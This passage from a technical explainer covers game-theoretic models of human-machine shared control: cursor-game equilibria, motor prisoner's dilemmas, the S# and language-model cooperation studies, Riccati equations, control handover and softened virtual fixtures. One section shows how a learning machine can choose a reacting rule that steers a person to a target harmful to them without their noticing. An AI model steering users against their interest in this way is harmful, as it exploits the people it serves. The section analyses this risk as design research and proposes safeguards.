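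They first separate the tasks themselves. In a *divisible* task, such as painting different walls of a house, each partner can finish a share without knowing anything about the other. In an *interactive* task, at least one partner needs the other, as when two people carry a heavy table. Either kind can be *agonistic*, meaning that one partner's progress helps the common task, or *antagonistic*, meaning that it harms the other partner. The cost functions then define the behaviour:

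| Behaviour | One player minimises | The other player minimises |
|---|---|---|
| Co-activity | Own error and effort | Own error and effort |
| Competition | Own error and effort, minus the partner's | Own error and effort, minus the partner's |
| Collaboration | Own error and effort, plus the partner's | Own error and effort, plus the partner's |
| Cooperation: master and slave | Master: own error and effort | Slave: the master's needs, ignoring own effort |
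| Cooperation: student and teacher | Student: own error and effort | Teacher: the student's needs, plus own effort |

Jarrassé and colleagues give "cooperation" yet another meaning. They use it for partners with unequal roles assigned before the task starts, and "collaboration" for equals who work out their roles as they go. They treat both as cooperative games, in which the partners can make binding commitments. But the cost functions in the table only describe what each player cares about and don't commit them to anything. If the partners in a collaboration weight everything equally, they have a common payoff.

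The rows for unequal roles are probably the most useful to a designer, because a machine can easily have a cost function that no sensible person would accept. A robot that ignores its own effort makes a good porter but a bad therapist, because stroke patients recover movement only when they actively try to move, not when they can rely on the robot to move their arm. Adding the robot's own effort to its cost function makes it leave work for the patient, which is how Jarrassé and colleagues define a teacher. Hafs and colleagues' wrist exoskeleton has an adjustable parameter that shifts the emphasis between the robot's effort and the human's, which changes the robot's behaviour in much the same way.

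The classification also shows which side has to understand the other. Equal partners have to interpret each other's actions, and so do competitors. When the roles are unequal, only the slave or the teacher has to. A machine in either of those roles therefore needs an estimate of the person's goal, but a machine in the master's role does not.

The car with two steering inputs doesn't fit any row of the table well. In the Nash version, each side's cost function contains only its own error and effort, as in co-activity, but the task can't be divided because the front wheels can point in only one direction. Jarrassé and colleagues classify reaching for different targets with the same object as competition, yet the driver in Na and Cole's model doesn't benefit from the controller's errors as such. If the designer based the driver's cost function on the competition row, the model would predict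 a driver who steers partly to disrupt the controller's plan.

### Two people, or one person with two hands

A cost function is an assumption about the person, and the assumption that people care about a partner's effort can be tested. Braun, Ortega and Wolpert (2009), in *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions*, turned the prisoner's dilemma into a game of physical effort. In their version of the classic story, two prisoners each serve three years if neither accuses the other and seven if both do. If only one accuses, that prisoner goes free and the other serves ten years. Each prisoner does better by accusing, whatever the other does, so the Nash equilibrium is for both to accuse, although both would serve less time if neither did.

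In the physical version, two people sat side by side and each held the handle of a robot. Each had to push a cursor forward to a target bar 15 cm wide within a second and a half, and could touch the bar anywhere along its width. The robots simulated springs that resisted the push. One end of the bar stood for cooperating and the other for defecting (accusing), and the stiffness of both springs depended on where both hands were. Let x be 0 at the cooperating end and 1 at the defecting end. Interpolating linearly between the prison sentences gives, up to a constant factor,

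K₁ = 3 − 3x₁ + 7x₂

K₂ = 3 − 3x₂ + 7x₁

A player who slides all the way to the defecting end makes their own spring three units softer and their partner's seven units stiffer. The sum of the two stiffnesses is 6 + 4x₁ + 4x₂, which is smallest when both players cooperate.

Eight pairs played 20 sets of 40 trials, and for each set the computer randomly chose which end of each bar meant cooperating and which meant defecting. Eight other people played alone, with one handle in each hand. Both groups started each set at chance level, when each of the four combinations of cooperating and defecting occurred about a quarter of the time. By the last 20 trials of a set, all eight pairs tended strongly towards mutual defection, and mutual cooperation had fallen well below chance. All eight solo players strongly preferred mutual cooperation, and their rate of mutual defection dropped almost to zero.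 Outcomes in which one hand exploited the other became rarer for solo players, while the equivalent outcomes for pairs stayed near chance.

A second game gave each player a more complicated choice. Two players moved a virtual mass to a target, and the position of the mass was the sum of their hand movements. One player saw and controlled only its vertical position, the other only its horizontal position, and each hand again pulled against a spring. At the Nash equilibrium, each player pulls only along their own axis. If both instead pull along the diagonal, no force is wasted, and each hand moves about 29% less than at the equilibrium and stores half as much energy in its spring.

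Eight pairs and eight solo players also played this game, each in 10 sets of 80 trials. (One figure caption gives the number as four, but the experiment's total of 48 participants fits eight.) On average, the pairs pulled close to their own axes and the solo players close to the diagonal. The split was less clear than in the first game, and some pairs and individuals ended up far from their group's typical solution. Braun and colleagues suggest that some participants had not finished learning the harder task.

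The weighted sum α J_h + (1 − α) J_r treats a driver and a controller as if they were two hands of one person. The solo players in Braun and colleagues' experiment held both handles and felt both springs, so reducing the total effort was in their own interest. The same springs produced the opposite result when two people held one handle each. When the two sides interact only through forces, a designer should therefore start from the Nash equilibrium unless there is a specific reason to expect cooperation.

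The experiments are weaker evidence that people reason strategically. In the formula for K₁, moving towards the defecting end softens the player's own spring by the same amount wherever the partner's hand is, so a player can discover this without thinking about the partner. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that in both games people could play their part of the equilibrium without knowing what their partner was doing.

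A later version of the experiment supports this simpler explanation. Lindig-León, Schmid and Braun (2021), in *Nash equilibria in human sensorimotor interactions explained by Q-learning with intrinsic costs*, found that the average hand position moved from 0.5 to about 0.7 over 40 trials, on a scale where 1 is full defection. The best-fitting model learned only from its own forces and avoided moving far from its usual position. So a person may drift towards a Nash equilibrium without knowing the machine's goal, but 40 trials may not be enough to reach it.

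The players also had little chance to cooperate deliberately. They couldn't see the partner's hand or feel the partner's spring, and they didn't know that their own movements were making the partner's work harder. They also knew how many trials there would be, which in theory removes any reward for building trust. Braun and colleagues note that players cooperate almost half the time in ordinary versions of the prisoner's dilemma, where people know the payoffs. The penalty here was muscular effort instead of money, and people may not feel that they have wronged someone by making a spring stiffer. The results therefore describe people who don't know that they are in a dilemma, as is the case for many drivers sharing a wheel with a controller.

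### Messages that bind nobody

In *Cooperating with machines*, Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018) studied players who did know the game and could, in some conditions, talk about it. The study first compared 25 existing algorithms for repeated games. The best overall, S++, learned to cooperate with copies of itself but not reliably with people. Across four games of at least 50 rounds each, S++ and its human partners reached the cooperative outcome in fewer than 30% of rounds. People playing one another did not cooperate consistently either.

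In these experiments, "cooperative outcome" means the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the players' gains over what each could guarantee itself. In some games, the players reach it by taking turns receiving the better payoff.

Crandall and colleagues then gave the algorithm a way to communicate, and called the result S#. S# first computes a range of compromises by maximising differently weighted sums of the two players' payoffs. This is the control engineer's formula, but S# uses it to generate proposals rather than to predict what the partner will do. It then turns five of the compromises into strategies, some of which only follow the compromise while others also punish a partner who breaks it. The punishment lasts until the partner has gained nothing by breaking the compromise, which makes keeping to it the partner's best choice.

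S# keeps a running estimate of the payoff it can realistically expect. It drops any strategy that can't deliver that payoff and favours those that fit the partner's latest proposal. It also describes its current strategy in set phrases. According to MIT Technology Review's *AI Can Beat Us at Poker*, people and algorithms chose from the same 19 phrases, including "Give me another chance" and "Do as I say, or I'll punish you". The phrases were not binding, but if a partner kept breaking promises, S# gave their proposals less and less weight.

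Three studies of people playing with the S# algorithm or with each other involved 220 participants and 472 repeated games. In the last study, 66 people played three games, including the prisoner's dilemma, through a screen that hid whether the partner was human. Without messages, neither pairs of people nor people paired with S# cooperated often. Messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation for both kinds of pair. Pairs of S# cooperated more often still, and even without messages they cooperated about as often as people who could exchange messages.

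Crandall and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to human behaviour. People often abandoned cooperation after it had begun, which almost always lowered their own payoffs, and many broke their promises. Crandall told BYU News that about half of the humans lied at some point. The messages worked even though they weren't binding. They also seem to have been essential, since the follow-up study *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation* (2020) notes that S# often fails to establish cooperation with people when it can't talk to them.

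A newer experiment replaces the fixed menu with free conversation. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Most played against the language model GPT-5.2 and were told that their partner was an AI. Each player earned 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 37 and the other player earned nothing. After each round, the game had an 80% chance of continuing.

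| Partner | Messages | Participants | Rounds in which both cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | None | 54 | 45.3% |
| AI | Before the first round | 72 | 81.2% |
| AI | Before every round | 54 | 83.2% |
| Human | Before every round | 54 | 69.0% |

These payoffs allow an agreement to hold without enforcement. Suppose both players cooperate until one defects, and then defect for the rest of the game. Lasting cooperation is worth 30/0.2 = 150 points on average, while defecting at once is worth 37 + 0.8 × 17/0.2 = 105. Keeping the agreement is in each player's interest, as Nash's approach requires, but so is defecting against a partner who always defects. The players have to work out which of the two equilibria they are in, and they can do this by sending a message.

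The messages mainly changed what people did and hardly affected the model's own behaviour. When nobody could talk, the model cooperated in at least 98% of opening rounds, while its human partners did so in only 50–65%. People almost always kept their promises to cooperate, but carried out their threats only about half the time.

The size of the effect is less certain than it appears in the table. Anwar and Georgalos ran the two conditions in which people talked to the AI at one university and the other two at another, so differences between the student groups could account for some of the gap. People also had up to two minutes to chat with the AI before each round but only 40 seconds with another person, which makes the comparison with human partners harder to interpret.

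A driver who has to swerve can't stop to negotiate, but a controller might get much of the benefit by explaining its plans before the drive starts, since a single conversation before the first round achieved nearly as much as one before every round. This assumes that messages work as well when the stakes are physical effort as when they are points on a screen, which none of these experiments tested. As a first step, Braun and colleagues suggested showing each player the force on the partner's hand and explaining that the player's own movements are causing it.

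## Solving the non-cooperative version: who leads and who anticipates whom

When the players can't talk and nothing binds them to an agreement, the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do. The cursor game has several such solutions, which all use the same cost functions and differ only in the players' expectations.

### Five solutions to one game

In the simplest case, neither player anticipates a reaction. Each treats the other's number as fixed and plays its best response, so h = m/3 − 2/15 and m = h. Substituting the second equation into the first gives 2h/3 = −2/15. The Nash equilibrium is therefore (−0.2, −0.2), where the person's cost is 0.144 and the machine's is 0.020.

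The Nash equilibrium depends only on the slope of each player's cost in its own action, so parts of each cost function have no effect on it. *The Impact of Social Value Orientation on Nash Equilibria* (Calderone and Oishi, 2024) shows this for quadratic games in general. The machine's cost, for example, contains the term h², which penalises a cursor far from the centre but has no slope in m. A designer could make that term ten times larger and the equilibrium would stay at (−0.2, −0.2). Such terms matter only when a player expects its action to influence the other player's.

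Suppose the person leads and anticipates that the machine will copy the cursor. Their best position is then h = 0.2, as in the earlier example of a copying machine, so the human-led Stackelberg equilibrium is (0.2, 0.2). The person's cost falls to 0.080 and the machine's stays at 0.020.

Now suppose the machine leads by committing to a fixed number. It anticipates the person's best response, in which the cursor moves a third as far as m does. The machine's cost therefore has the total slope

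dc_M/dm = (m − h) + ⅓(2h − m) = ⅔m − ⅓h

This is zero when h = 2m, and combining that with the person's best response gives m = −0.08 and h = −0.16. The costs are 0.108 for the person and 0.016 for the machine, which is the lowest cost the machine can get with any fixed number. Both players do better than at the Nash equilibrium. A leader of this kind can't do worse than at Nash, because it could always commit to its Nash action, but the follower has no such guarantee. (In simulations of a driver and a controller sharing a steering wheel, Yeravdekar (2020), in *Modelling Human-Automation Interactions in a Haptic Shared Control Framework*, also found that a Stackelberg solution could follow the path better than the Nash one.)

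The machine can do better still by committing to a rule instead of a number. If the rule is m = Lh, the person's best position is

h = (22L − 10) / (35L² − 50L + 75)

The numerator is zero at L = 5/11. With that slope, moving the cursor a little to the right of the centre directly raises the person's cost by 2/15 per unit, and the machine's reaction lowers it by the same amount. Moving in either direction doesn't help, so the person stays at h = 0. The machine then plays m = 0 and reaches its own optimum, with a cost of zero, while the person's cost is 0.096. This is a **reverse Stackelberg equilibrium**, in which the leader commits to a policy that reacts to the follower in order to shape the follower's choice.

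In the last solution, each player expects the other to react. Economists call this expectation a *conjecture*. Here it is a slope, such as how far the cursor will move if m moves by one unit. In a **consistent conjectural variations equilibrium**, each player's rule is the best one given its conjecture, and each conjecture correctly describes how the other player reacts.

One way to find this equilibrium is to begin with the copying machine, which expects no reaction at all. If something pushes m up by one unit against that machine, the person moves the cursor 0.2 units the other way. So the correct conjecture about the person is L_H = −0.2. A machine with that conjecture does best with the rule m = L_M h, where

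L_M = (1 − 2L_H) / (1 − L_H)

which comes to 7/6. But the person reacts differently to this steeper rule, with a slope of about −0.35, and the machine's best reply to that is steeper again, about 1.26. The steps shrink, and the process settles at L_M ≈ 1.35 and L_H ≈ −0.54, with the players at about (0.276, 0.373).

| Who anticipates whom | (h, m) | c_H | c_M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (Nash) | (−0.2, −0.2) | 0.144 | 0.020 |
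| Person anticipates the machine (human-led Stackelberg) | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Machine commits to a number (machine-led Stackelberg) | (−0.16, −0.08) | 0.108 | 0.016 |
| Machine commits to a reacting policy (reverse Stackelberg) | (0, 0) | 0.096 | 0 |
| Each anticipates the other's reactions (consistent conjectures) | (0.276, 0.373) | 0.060 | 0.043 |

With these particular cost functions, the person's cost is highest at the Nash equilibrium, and any kind of anticipation, even by the machine, lowers it. This does not hold in general.

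### The speed of the machine

Chasnov and colleagues tested these predictions in three experiments, each with 20 people recruited online. The screen and the instructions were the same in all three, and only the machine's algorithm changed.

In the first experiment, the machine repeatedly took a small step down the slope of its own cost:

m ← m − α(m − h)

It did this 60 times a second. With α = 1, it copied the cursor at once, and with α = 0.003, it took nearly four seconds to close half the distance to a stationary cursor. With α = 0, the software held m at −0.2. Each person played two 40-second trials at each of seven speeds, in random order.

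People put the cursor at the Nash equilibrium when α = 0 and at the human-led Stackelberg equilibrium when α = 1, even though nobody had told them that there was a machine to anticipate. At each extreme, their positions did not differ significantly from the equilibrium predicted for it, but did differ significantly from the one predicted for the other extreme.

The machine's speed matters because people search by nudging the cursor and watching the rectangle, so they can't hold m fixed. If they followed the slope of c_H with m held fixed, play could only come to rest at the Nash equilibrium, however fast the machine was. With a copying machine at (−0.2, −0.2), a nudge of 0.1 to the right moves both numbers and cuts the person's cost from 0.144 to 0.116, so they keep going. With a slow machine, m has barely moved by the time the person reads the rectangle, and the same nudge appears to raise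 the cost.

Some algebra fills in the speeds between. Suppose that by the time the person reads the rectangle, the machine has covered a share s of the distance that the cursor moved. The person then comes to rest at

h = (22s − 10) / (10s + 50)

This is −0.2 when s = 0, zero when s = 5/11 and 0.2 when s = 1, so a machine of medium speed should bring play to its own optimum without any attempt to steer. *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game*, a follow-up study, found something similar. It tested versions of the game in which the person, the machine or both controlled two numbers, with 30 people in each version. When both controlled two numbers, people again moved from near the Nash equilibrium to near the human-led one as the machine got faster. At a middle speed they ended up near the centre, where the machine's cost was close to zero.

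The follow-up also helps address a weakness in the original evidence for the Nash end. At α = 0, the software fixed the machine's number at its Nash value, so the result shows only that people find their best response to a fixed number. In the follow-up, people also ended up near the Nash equilibrium against a machine that adapted slowly. When each player controlled two numbers, the machine started close to equilibrium, with both of its numbers at 0.1 against a Nash value of 0.13. But the pattern was similar when the machine controlled one number and started much further away, at 0.1 against a Nash value of 0.37.

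The display that showed the cost at many points, as a grid of shaded dots around the cursor, pulled people towards the Nash equilibrium. Each dot showed what the cost would be there if the machine's numbers stayed the same. This forecast is wrong when the machine reacts. People who follow it are in effect ignoring that reaction, and in this game, too, the person's cost is higher at the Nash equilibrium. A designer who adds information to a display should therefore check whether that information accounts for the machine's response.

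The goals stayed the same in all of these trials. A designer who picks an update speed to make a controller feel smooth may also determine which equilibrium the person reaches.

### A machine that predicts reactions

In the second experiment, the machine estimated how the person would react. The experiment had ten pairs of 20-second trials. Both trials in a pair used the same slope L_M, but one added a small constant to m. The machine divided the change in the cursor by the change in m to calculate its conjecture L_H, then used the formula above to update L_M before the next pair.

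By the end, the slopes of both players' rules did not differ significantly from the consistent conjectural variations equilibrium. The players' positions did differ significantly from that equilibrium, although they had moved significantly beyond the human-led equilibrium at (0.2, 0.2).

The machine's better predictions raised its cost. In theory, its first update, from a slope of 1 to 7/6, raises the cost from 0.020 to 0.031, and the cost reaches 0.043 at the equilibrium. The median results also moved in the person's favour and against the machine. This happens for the same reason that a fixed prediction of the driver fails. The conjecture is correct only for the machine's current rule, but the machine uses it to choose a new rule.

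### A machine that steers

The third algorithm avoided this mistake by measuring the machine's cost directly. Trials again came in pairs, but the machine's rule had a slightly different slope in each. If the steeper rule gave the machine a higher cost, the machine made its rule less steep, and vice versa. The algorithm needed no model of the person and no estimate of c_H. In theory this procedure, called policy gradient descent, should lead from the copying rule to a slope of 5/11, and so to the machine's optimum at (0, 0).

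After ten rounds, the median positions were close to (0, 0) and did not differ significantly from it. The machine's cost did not differ significantly from zero either. But the slopes of the rules still differed significantly from the predicted ones, which suggests that the machine hadn't finished learning.

The non-significant result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the p-values for the two positions were 0.06 and 0.07, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The published p-values and effect sizes also fit ten data points better than 20, and with 20 the same test statistic would have been right at the threshold. The repeat experiments are stronger evidence for steering. Chasnov and colleagues repeated the experiment with a machine that started from m = 0 instead of from copying, and again with nine different targets for the machine. In the later rounds of both, the middle half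 of people's results included the machine's target. They also repeated all three experiments with non-quadratic cost functions and got similar results.

In each trial, the people in these experiments found roughly the best position available to them, so they weren't careless or irrational. The machine had the advantage because it determined which positions they could choose from.

### When the machine's goal is not the user's

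In the cursor game, being steered isn't especially bad for the person, whose cost of 0.096 is well below the 0.144 at the Nash equilibrium. But the same method works for other targets, including harmful ones. To hold the person at a target (h\*, m\*), the machine can use the rule

m = L(h − h\*) + m\*

and choose L so that, at the target, the machine's reaction exactly cancels whatever the person would gain by moving. For these costs such an L exists for every target except those where a small change in m would make no difference to the person.

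The point (1, −1), for example, is bad for both players. With L = 55/41 (about 1.34), the person's lowest cost anywhere on the screen is 1.589, at the right-hand edge. A person who searches carefully will settle there, at almost 20 times the cost they would have if they led against a copying machine, and cannot tell from the rectangle that a lower cost was possible. The calculation shows that optimising well does not by itself protect a person from a bad outcome. However, Chasnov and colleagues tested only targets within 0.1 of the centre in each direction, so nobody has shown that people would follow a machine this far.

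A machine can also end up steering people without being designed to. Calderone and Oishi describe earlier work by Sadigh and colleagues in which an automated car estimated a driver's goals and planned its route based on the driver's expected response. The car sometimes cut off or blocked the driver because doing so was efficient for the car.

A person who understood that the steering machine learns from the costs it measures could resist by reasoning at the same level. They could deliberately respond badly to rules they disliked, which would teach the machine to avoid those rules. The machine could then learn to anticipate this, and the escalation could continue indefinitely. Chasnov and colleagues saw no sign of such an escalation, and people who don't know that a machine is learning from them have no reason to start one. A designer who wants to protect users will therefore probably have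 to limit the machine, for example by restricting the rules it may use or letting the person switch it off.

The same leverage can also work in the person's favour. In *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum*, Isa, Ratliff and Burden (2025) built a machine to find the best point for the person without knowing their cost function. The machine tests its estimate of that point in two trials, first holding its number at the estimate and then using a sloped rule that passes through it. If the estimate is right, the slope gives the person no reason to move. If they do move, the machine bases its next estimate on where they settle.

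In the cursor game with Isa and colleagues' settings, a machine that starts from (0, 0) should reach an estimate of about (0.085, 0.723) after four rounds and then close in on the person's true optimum, (0.1, 0.7). Their own tests used a simpler cost, ½h² + ½m², in which the best h doesn't depend on a fixed m. The machine's estimates consistently approached the true minimum in tests with 80 people in the one-dimensional game and 60 more in higher-dimensional versions. The experimenters chose the cost and showed it on the screen, so the tests don't cover people whose goals are vague or changing.

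### Games that run over time

In a game that runs over time with open-loop information, the designer can treat each player's planned sequence of actions as one list of numbers. If the game is also linear-quadratic, the designer can then compute the Nash equilibrium the same way as in the cursor game.

With feedback information, each player chooses a rule for reacting to the state, and the rules depend on each other. The one-dimensional case shows how. Let x be a deviation that both players want to keep small, with

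dx/dt = a x + b₁u₁ + b₂u₂

Here a is the rate at which the deviation grows by itself, u₁ and u₂ are the players' actions, and b₁ and b₂ are the strengths of their effects. Player i minimises the total over time of q_i x² + r_i u_i², where q_i weights deviation and r_i weights effort.

Suppose player i's remaining cost from state x is p_i x². The player's best rule is then u_i = −(b_i p_i / r_i) x, a push against the deviation that grows with p_i. Writing s_i for b_i²/r_i, the correction that a player gets for a given cost of effort, the two unknowns p₁ and p₂ must satisfy

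q₁ + 2(a − s₂p₂) p₁ − s₁p₁² = 0

q₂ + 2(a − s₁p₁) p₂ − s₂p₂² = 0

These are the **coupled Riccati equations** of the game. In the first one, q₁ is player 1's cost from the deviation itself. The bracket is the deviation's growth rate after player 2's correction, so the middle term is how player 1's future cost would change if player 1 did nothing. The last term is the reduction in cost from player 1's own action, net of the cost of effort. An ordinary control problem has only one such equation, without the s₂p₂ term. Only this term couples the first equation to the second, so player 1 can't calculate p₁ without knowing p₂. With more state variables, the p's become matrices, but the structure is the same.

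A single quadratic equation of this type has one solution that keeps the deviation under control. A coupled pair can have several. Suppose a person and a robot hold a tall load upright, and x is its tilt. Let a = 1, so that an uncorrected tilt keeps growing, and let both players have q = 0.36 and b = r = 1. The person's equation then gives

p₁ = (1 − p₂) + √((1 − p₂)² + 0.36)

and the robot's is the same with the subscripts swapped. If the robot corrects strongly, with p₂ = 1.8, the person's best reply is a light touch, p₁ = 0.2. If the person uses a light touch, the robot's best reply is 1.8. So this is a Nash equilibrium, and so is the reverse, in which the person does nine-tenths of the work. In a third equilibrium both use about 0.81. Somebody has to stop the load from falling, but the equations don't determine who.

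The equal split has the lowest total cost, 1.63 for a starting tilt of one unit compared with 2.0 for each of the other two equilibria, but it is unstable. If the robot corrects slightly more than its share, the person's best reply is to ease off by more than the robot's increase, and the robot then does best to correct even more. Whether they take turns or adjust gradually, the players drift towards an equilibrium in which one of them does nearly all the correcting. This matters if the designer wants the person to stay active, as in rehabilitation. Software that solves the equations will return one of the three equilibria, possibly without warning that the others exist, and the person may settle into a different one. A fixed finishing time usually removes the ambiguity, because the computer can work backwards from the end to a single equilibrium.

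People seem to settle into a stable pattern. In a second experiment with the wrist exoskeleton, Hafs and colleagues had 20 people alternate between two minutes with the game-based assistance and one minute without it, for ten trials. For a representative participant, the controller's estimates of the person's cost weights levelled off after about 20 seconds. Hafs and colleagues call the result an "apparent" Nash equilibrium, a sensible caution because steady behaviour alone doesn't prove that each side is playing a best response.

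### Potential games and handing over control

Designers can avoid some of these difficulties by building a **potential game**, which has a single function Φ, called the potential. When any one player changes its action and the others don't, that player's cost changes by the same amount as Φ. In a *weighted* potential game, the two changes only have to be proportional.

The cursor game is a weighted potential game, with

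Φ = (3/2)h² + (2/5)h + ½m² − hm

The slope of Φ in h is three times that of c_H, and its slope in m equals that of c_M. Φ is lowest at (−0.2, −0.2), which is the Nash equilibrium.

Designers like potential games because these games replace two linked problems with a single minimisation. Any minimum of Φ is a Nash equilibrium. When players take turns lowering their own costs, each improvement also lowers Φ, so they never return to an earlier combination of actions. If each player has a finite number of actions, they must stop at an equilibrium.

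At the Nash equilibrium of the cursor game, the potential Φ is at its lowest but the person has the highest cost in the table of solutions, so the potential doesn't measure how well the players are doing. The guarantee also assumes that each player treats the other's action as fixed. Against a fast machine, people ended up at (0.2, 0.2), where Φ is 0.12, compared with −0.04 at the Nash equilibrium.

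A common-payoff game is the simplest potential game, because the shared cost is itself the potential. Banik and Hovakimyan (2025), in *Flip Co-op*, start from such a game to model how a person and an automatic system hand control to each other. Only one of them controls the vehicle, or other system, at any time. At each step, each player either stays idle or acts to change who is in control, and acting has a small cost. The rules favour the person:

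- When the person is in control, the machine gets it only if the person asks for a takeover and the machine accepts.
- When the machine is in control, the person gets it for certain if both act, and with probability p if only the person acts. If the person does nothing, the machine keeps it.

Suppose the person is in control. Let v_H be the expected future cost if that continues and v_A the expected future cost if the machine takes over. Let f_H and f_A be the players' costs of acting. Banik and Hovakimyan's solution is that both should act if

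v_A + f_H + f_A ≤ v_H

and both should stay idle otherwise. In other words, they should switch when the benefit covers the cost of switching. For linear-quadratic systems, Banik and Hovakimyan derive formulas that let a computer work out these decisions in advance. Their example is a vehicle following a path, where the best decision differs between straight and curved stretches.

Their theorem describes this equilibrium as unique, which is true only if the players can choose their actions jointly. Take v_H = 10, v_A = 4 and a cost of 1 for each action:

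| Shared cost | Machine idle | Machine accepts |
|---|---|---|
| **Person idle** | 10 | 11 |
| **Person asks** | 11 | 6 |

If both players act, they are at a Nash equilibrium with a cost of 6. They are also at an equilibrium if both stay idle, because acting alone adds 1 to the cost and changes nothing else. The two could therefore stay stuck at a cost of 10 even though they want the same thing. A potential function guarantees that players who lower their costs one at a time will eventually stop, but not that they will reach the best outcome.

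Taking control back is easier because the person doesn't need to coordinate with the machine. If the machine is in control and the two future costs are reversed, a person who acts alone with p = 0.9 has an expected cost of 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 10 + 1 = 5.6, compared with 10 for doing nothing. The override lets them break the deadlock, so it is useful even when the person and machine agree completely about the goal. A designer could get the same benefit for a handover in the other direction by programming the machine to accept every reasonable request.

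Banik and Hovakimyan also extend the model to people and machines whose goals differ somewhat, by looking for a potential function that still tracks both sets of incentives. The extension applies only when such a function exists.

### Softening the equilibrium

At a Nash equilibrium, the two players may push against each other. This problem is familiar in remote surgery and other teleoperation, where engineers use *virtual fixtures*, forces on the operator's handle that guide a tool along a path. A stiff fixture keeps the tool on the path but also resists an operator who deliberately leaves the path.

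Inui and Ryu (2025), in *SoftNash*, add one term to the robot's cost function that penalises any difference between the robot's action u_r and a scaled copy of the person's command, αu_h. A single number τ, the softness, sets the weight of this penalty. In one dimension, with the next state given by ax + bu_r, the robot's best response is

u_r = (τ α u_h − a b p x) / (r + τ + b²p)

where r is the weight on the robot's effort and p measures the future cost of an error. When τ = 0, the person's command drops out and the robot simply corrects the error. As τ grows, the correction shrinks and the robot's action approaches αu_h, so that it goes along with the person.

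In the experiment, 12 people used a stylus attached to a small robot to follow a moving target in three dimensions. Each completed a one-minute trial in each of eight modes, including a conventional fixture and no assistance. Inui and Ryu measured the tracking error and the energy the fixture used to push against the person's movement. The participants also rated their sense of control and their workload.

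| Mode | Average error | Opposing energy | Sense of control (1–7) | Workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional fixture | about 9 mm | 0.053 J | 2.05 | 44.0 |
| τ = 0 | about 9 mm | 0.040 J | 2.68 | 43.9 |
| τ = 2 | about 9 mm | 0.012 J | 5.39 | 26.8 |
| τ = 8 | about 14 mm | at most 0.014 J | 6.18 | 57.8 |
| No assistance | about 15 mm | 0 | 6.37 | 65.0 |

With τ = 2, people were about as accurate as with the conventional fixture, felt much more in control and found the task easier. With only twelve participants, the study can't rule out a small loss of accuracy. A softer fixture tends to oppose people less simply because it pushes less, so Inui and Ryu divided the opposing energy by the total force delivered. That ratio still fell by about half for τ between 1 and 3. Softening the fixture further didn't keep helping, because at τ = 8 people had to do most of the tracking themselves.

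The term "Nash" fits this model only loosely. Inui and Ryu define a cost function for the person, but the robot takes the person's command as given, and only the robot's action appears in the equation of motion. Mathematically, the robot solves a one-player problem, so the model doesn't predict how people will change their commands when τ changes. This matters less while τ is fixed and the designer can test a few values. Inui and Ryu suggest adjusting τ to each user and task in future. If the robot did this during use, the person would be playing against a machine that adapts, and the speed of the adjustment could affect the behaviour the two settle into.

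## Solving the cooperative version: weights, bargaining and a shared target

At most of the equilibria in the cursor game, both players could do better by changing their actions together. In a supplement to the experiments, Chasnov and colleagues compared the equilibria that people reached with the Pareto-optimal outcomes, and only the machine's optimum was both. Cooperative methods consider only Pareto-optimal outcomes, and the hard part is choosing among them.

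### One weight, many compromises

The usual way to find these outcomes is to minimise a joint cost

J = α c_H + (1 − α) c_M

for each value of the authority weight α between 0 and 1. Every minimum is Pareto-optimal, because an outcome that was better for one player and no worse for the other would have a lower J. When both costs are convex (bowl-shaped), as in the cursor game, varying α traces the whole set.

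Setting the slopes of J in h and m to zero gives two linear equations, whose solution is

h = α(36 − 28α) / (225 − 165α + 20α²)

m = α(102 − 46α) / (225 − 165α + 20α²)

The solution is the machine's optimum, (0, 0), at α = 0 and the person's, (0.1, 0.7), at α = 1. Equal weights give the earlier compromise at about (0.075, 0.268), where the total cost is 0.062, compared with 0.164 at the Nash equilibrium. The machine's cost at the compromise is 0.0214, slightly above its Nash cost of 0.020, so a designer who cared only about the machine's task would reject it. Any α below about 0.49 leaves both players better off than at Nash.

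Equal weights are also not fully neutral, because their effect depends on the units. If the designer recorded the machine's cost in units a tenth the size, every value of c_M would be ten times larger, and equal weights would give (0.014, 0.042) instead. There is no natural way to convert between a driver's effort and a controller's path error, so someone has to choose the conversion rate.

### Bargaining over the weight

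Nash bargaining avoids the problem of units by measuring each player's gain from the disagreement point. If the players would end up at the Nash equilibrium without a deal, the solution is the outcome that maximises

(0.144 − c_H)(0.020 − c_M)

Among the Pareto-optimal outcomes, this product is largest where α/(1 − α) equals the machine's gain divided by the person's. That happens at α ≈ 0.20, with the players at about (0.031, 0.096) and costs of about 0.074 for the person and 0.0026 for the machine. The person's cost falls by 0.070 and the machine's by only 0.017, even though the person's weight is just 0.20. Changing the units would change α but not the outcome.

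Franceschi, Pedrocchi and Beschi (2023), in *Human–Robot Role Arbitration via Differential Game Theory*, mention two alternative bargaining rules for setting α, which give different weights. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each player the same fraction of the most it could gain without making the other worse off than at the disagreement point. In the cursor game, that fraction is about 76%. The egalitarian solution makes the smaller of the two gains as large as possible. In the cursor game, it selects the machine's optimum, because the machine can gain at most 0.020 and the person gains more than that even there.

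| Rule | α | (h, m) | c_H | c_M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement (Nash equilibrium) | – | (−0.2, −0.2) | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Equal weights | 0.50 | (0.075, 0.268) | 0.040 | 0.0214 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.27 | (0.041, 0.130) | 0.066 | 0.0048 |
| Nash bargaining | 0.20 | (0.031, 0.096) | 0.074 | 0.0026 |
| Egalitarian | 0 | (0, 0) | 0.096 | 0 |

The disagreement point matters as much as the rule. Suppose the machine would copy the cursor if there were no agreement, so the person could count on the human-led equilibrium and its cost of 0.080. Nash bargaining then gives α ≈ 0.34 and costs of about 0.058 and 0.0085. By choosing how the machine behaves without an agreement, the designer strongly influences which agreement counts as "fair".

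### Splitting a total

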